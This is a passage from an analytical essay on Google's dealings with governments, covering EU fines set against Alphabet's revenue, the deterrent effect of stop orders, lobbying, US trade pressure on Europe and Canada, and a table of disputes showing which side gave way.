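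| Android fine, in the 2026 accounts | $5.2 billion | 3.7 days | 12 days |
| Highest ordinary fine under the Act (10 percent of 2025 revenue) | $40.3 billion | 29 days | 91 days |

Delay also makes a fine easier to pay. When the Commission announced the Android fine in 2018, it equalled about two weeks of Alphabet's revenue. By the time Alphabet lost its last appeal, the company had grown so much that the fine came to less than four days' revenue.

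A fine deters a company only if it is larger than the expected gain from breaking the law. Suppose a practice earns $1 billion a year for five years, and the company thinks it has an even chance of getting caught. A fine of $3 billion then has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, against a gain of $5 billion. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion for the company to expect to lose money.

An order to stop would take away the $1 billion in every later year, so the company could not treat it as a one-off expense. In July the Commission gave Google 60 days to stop favouring its own services in search and to stop restricting app developers. After that, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion, the maximum would be about $55 million a day, or $20 billion a year. Google could afford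 that for a while, but few practices would earn enough to justify it.

Google's reaction suggests that it is more concerned about the required changes than the fine. *EU regulator slaps $1 billion fine on Google over DMA violations* (Rao, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the company had to remove features such as instant hotel and flight prices. Google also said that earlier removals had led to far fewer bookings. It has a clear interest in saying this, but a change that reduces bookings would cost it money for as long as the order lasts. Rao reports that Google has also proposed ways to apply the changes to AI Mode and AI Overviews, so the order could affect products that hardly existed when the investigation began in 2024.

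One weakness of orders is that Google designs the changes they require. After the European Commission's 2017 decision on shopping results, Google let rival comparison sites bid for places in its shopping box, but many of them complained for years that this helped them little. A regulator needs its own engineers, and usually several rounds of correction, to find out whether a new design treats rivals equally.

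### Lobbying, and help from Washington

Google also tries to influence laws before governments pass them. Alphabet reported spending roughly $15 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, about 16 minutes of its current revenue. It can therefore lobby on almost any bill that affects it, though oil, drug and defence companies do the same. In January 2025 Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

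A leaked plan from 2020 shows how Google hoped to weaken the EU's coming digital laws. One of its aims was to get American officials to push back against Thierry Breton, the European commissioner promoting the laws. Pichai apologised to Breton after the plan became public.

American officials have since put much more pressure on Europe than that plan proposed. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs within hours. In December the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in response to the EU's treatment of American ones, and the State Department barred Breton from entering the United States. No public evidence shows that Google asked for any of these steps, but it benefits from them, as do Apple, Meta and Amazon.

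In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on the revenue of large digital companies, including Google, which had opposed the tax for years without success. Two days later, the night before the first payments were due, Canada gave in and dropped it.

The EU has kept enforcing its rules. In July 2026 alone, the Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants and to share search data, then fined it €890 million. The threats may have made the Commission more lenient, but the size of the fine is weak evidence of that. Although it was only about 2.5 percent of the maximum ordinary fine, the Commission's 2025 fines on Apple and Meta were even smaller.

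### Overriding, serving or bargaining

The record contains no clear case in which Google defeated a national government that was determined to get its way. Mostly it bargained, and the result depended on what each side could do to the other:

| Dispute | Who gave way | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, payments for news | Both | Google needed the market, and the government wanted to keep Search |
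| Canada, payments for news | Both | Meta had already blocked news, so publishers needed a deal |
| California, payments for news | Mostly the legislature | A single state has less power to set terms |
| Russia, voting app | Google | Threats against its staff |
| United States, immigration apps | Google, by its own account unasked | Unclear, perhaps fear of pressure from its home government |
| EU, contracts with phone makers | Google | Court orders, after a long delay |

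Google seems most obedient to governments whose officials can imprison its staff or damage many of its businesses at once. The US government is better able than any other to damage those businesses, because it buys Google's cloud services and AI, enforces competition law against the company, and negotiates with the foreign governments that regulate it. This helps explain why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, though its managers also told staff that they were proud of working with the military.

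Owning many businesses does not clearly help Google in these disputes. A company with a cloud, an app store and a video site can offer a government more than a company with only one of them, but it also has more to lose. A government that wants to control what people can find, install or watch can also pressure one company instead of three.

These cases also include only disputes that became public. When Google quietly refuses a demand, or a government drops a plan because Google objects, neither has much reason to announce it. The published cases probably overstate how often the two sides fight and understate how often they settle privately. In Russia, voters who had planned to use Navalny's app learned of the outcome when they could no longer download it.
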